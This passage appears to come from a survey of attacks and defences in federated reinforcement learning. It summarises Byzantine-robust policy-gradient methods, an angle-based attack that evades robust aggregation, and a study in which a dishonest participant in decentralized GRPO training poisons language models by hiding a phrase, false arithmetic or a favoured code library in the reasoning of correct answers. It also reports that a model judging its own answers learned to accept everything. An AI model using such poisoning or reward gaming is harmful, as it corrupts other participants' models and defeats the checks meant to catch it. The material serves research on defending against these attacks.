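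Both methods need a trusted server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla et al., 2024) presents a method that works without one. Without a server, a Byzantine participant can send different values to different recipients, so honest participants' models drift apart even if they all use the same robust rule. The method therefore adds an agreement step after each update, in which participants exchange their weights for several rounds. Each round at least halves the largest distance between honest models, so ten rounds shrink it by a factor of at least 1,000. In each round, every participant sends its whole network to every other participant.

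The guarantee holds if fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine. If their number stays fixed while the federation grows, each honest participant needs fewer trajectories. If their fraction stays fixed, the guaranteed rate only matches that of a single agent using plain policy gradient. In experiments with 3 Byzantine participants out of 13, though, the method learned faster than an agent on its own and nearly matched an attack-free federation on CartPole and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. On CartPole, participants that acted at random barely affected even a plain average, so withstanding the simplest attacks on the simplest tasks is weak evidence that a defence works.

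### Attacks on the direction of the update

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) showed that these filters can still fail. Earlier attacks tried to maximise the distance between the aggregated updates with and without the attack, which can produce a longer update in the same direction. Their attack maximises the angle between the two updates instead.

The attacker starts from the honest aggregate, scaled to length 1, and adds a multiple of a vector that points against the average update. It adjusts the multiple until the angle stops growing, then adjusts the length of the false update in the same way to get past the filter. The policy drifts only slightly in each round, but the drift accumulates.

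The experiments used REINFORCE-type policy gradients, with 9 malicious agents out of 30. On CartPole, FedPG-BR's reward fell from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attacker could see only its own agents' updates. With the median on LunarLander, the reward fell from 219.3 to −33.3. Earlier attacks did not seriously harm FedPG-BR in these tests. The attacker has to know which rule the server uses.

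The defence divides the agents into groups, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. The deployed agent runs all the policies and takes the action that most of them choose, or the geometric median if actions are continuous. In tests with five groups, FedPG-BR scored 500 on CartPole under the attack. The defence remained vulnerable when the groups used a plain average instead of a robust rule.

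The theorem guarantees the vote's result as long as the malicious agents number no more than half the leading action's margin over the runner-up. Each malicious agent can spoil at most one group, which takes a vote from the leading action and may give it to the runner-up. With five groups, the result is therefore safe against two malicious agents if all the groups agree, and against none if they split three to two. The experiments had nine malicious agents, so the theorem doesn't explain why the defence worked. The robust rules inside the groups must have contributed, although the same rules failed when all 30 agents trained one policy.

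For continuous actions, the theorem limits how far an attack can move the combined action. Let w be the largest distance between one group's action and the combined action before the attack. With five groups, one malicious agent can shift the combined action by at most 2.7w, and two can shift it by at most 6w. If the groups have learned different but equally good behaviours, w can be large.

| Study | Local learner | What participants send | Byzantine share covered by the guarantee |
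|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Plain policy gradient, PPO | Networks after 50 local steps | No guarantee |
| Fan and colleagues | Variance-reduced policy gradient | Gradients | Under half |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Variance-reduced policy gradient | Gradient estimates | Under half |
| Jordan and colleagues | Variance-reduced policy gradient | Gradients and weights | Under a quarter |
| Fang and colleagues | REINFORCE-type policy gradient | Policy updates | At most 2 agents with five groups |

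Only the study without a robust rule uses PPO. A PPO federation would differ from the others in at least two ways that matter for robust rules, because its participants would take many local steps and would also send critics.

### Language models that learn from each other's answers

Participants can also train together by exchanging text instead of gradients or weights, as in decentralised training with GRPO, an adaptation of PPO for language models. Each participant's model answers a set of questions and sends its answers to the others. Every participant then scores all the answers and updates its own model. *Hail to the Thief*, a post by Gensyn, a company that develops such training, points out that existing defences look for outliers among numerical updates and so do not carry over directly to text.

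*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a weakness in the reward, which usually checks only the format and the final answer. A dishonest participant can send a response that has a correct answer but unwanted content in its reasoning. The response earns the full reward, and GRPO applies one advantage to every token in it, so honest participants' models learn the unwanted content too.

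The researchers trained four models of 1.5 billion weights, one of them dishonest, on mathematics and programming questions. They averaged the results over five runs of 100 iterations.

| What the attacker taught | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations |
| A false piece of arithmetic | In about 90% of answers |
| Use of the attacker's code library | In over 50% of answers |
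| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

GRPO normalises advantages within each group of answers to the same question, which makes a small share of poisoned answers effective. If the poisoned answers all earn 1 and the honest ones all earn 0, the poisoned answers' total advantage divided by the group size is √(p(1 − p)), where p is their share of the group. This is 0.5 when half the answers are poisoned and 0.4 when a fifth are. As the honest models improve, more of their answers earn the full reward and the poisoned ones lose their advantage. If every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy gradient, even if some of its answers are poisoned.

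These experiments do not test clipping, because each model took one update per batch and clipping cannot act on the first step. With several steps per batch, clipping might slow the attack. If an honest model gave a word a probability of one in a million, raising it to a half would take at least 72 iterations with ratios kept to at most 1.2. Without clipping, the phrase spread in 40. Blagoev and colleagues tested a related restraint, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. At both strengths they tried, it gave minimal protection and made ordinary learning worse.

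They propose two defences that examine the answers themselves. If all participants have the same model, each can check whether every word of an incoming answer is among its own model's 50 most likely words at that point. This check stopped the phrase and the code library. It missed the false arithmetic because a wrong digit is often among the 50, and it missed the long answers because the attacker obtained them from the model itself.

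The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge and sets the reward to zero if the judge rejects the answer. According to the paper, this stopped the phrase and the code library completely, but the company's post says that the researchers did not manage to use the judge on programming tasks. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers got through again. In a separate check, the judge also rejected about a quarter of the good answers.

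When the researchers used the model being trained as its own judge, it learned to accept everything, because it was rewarded for its answers but not for correct judgements. They tested neither defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they expect that text written to manipulate the judge could get past the judge.
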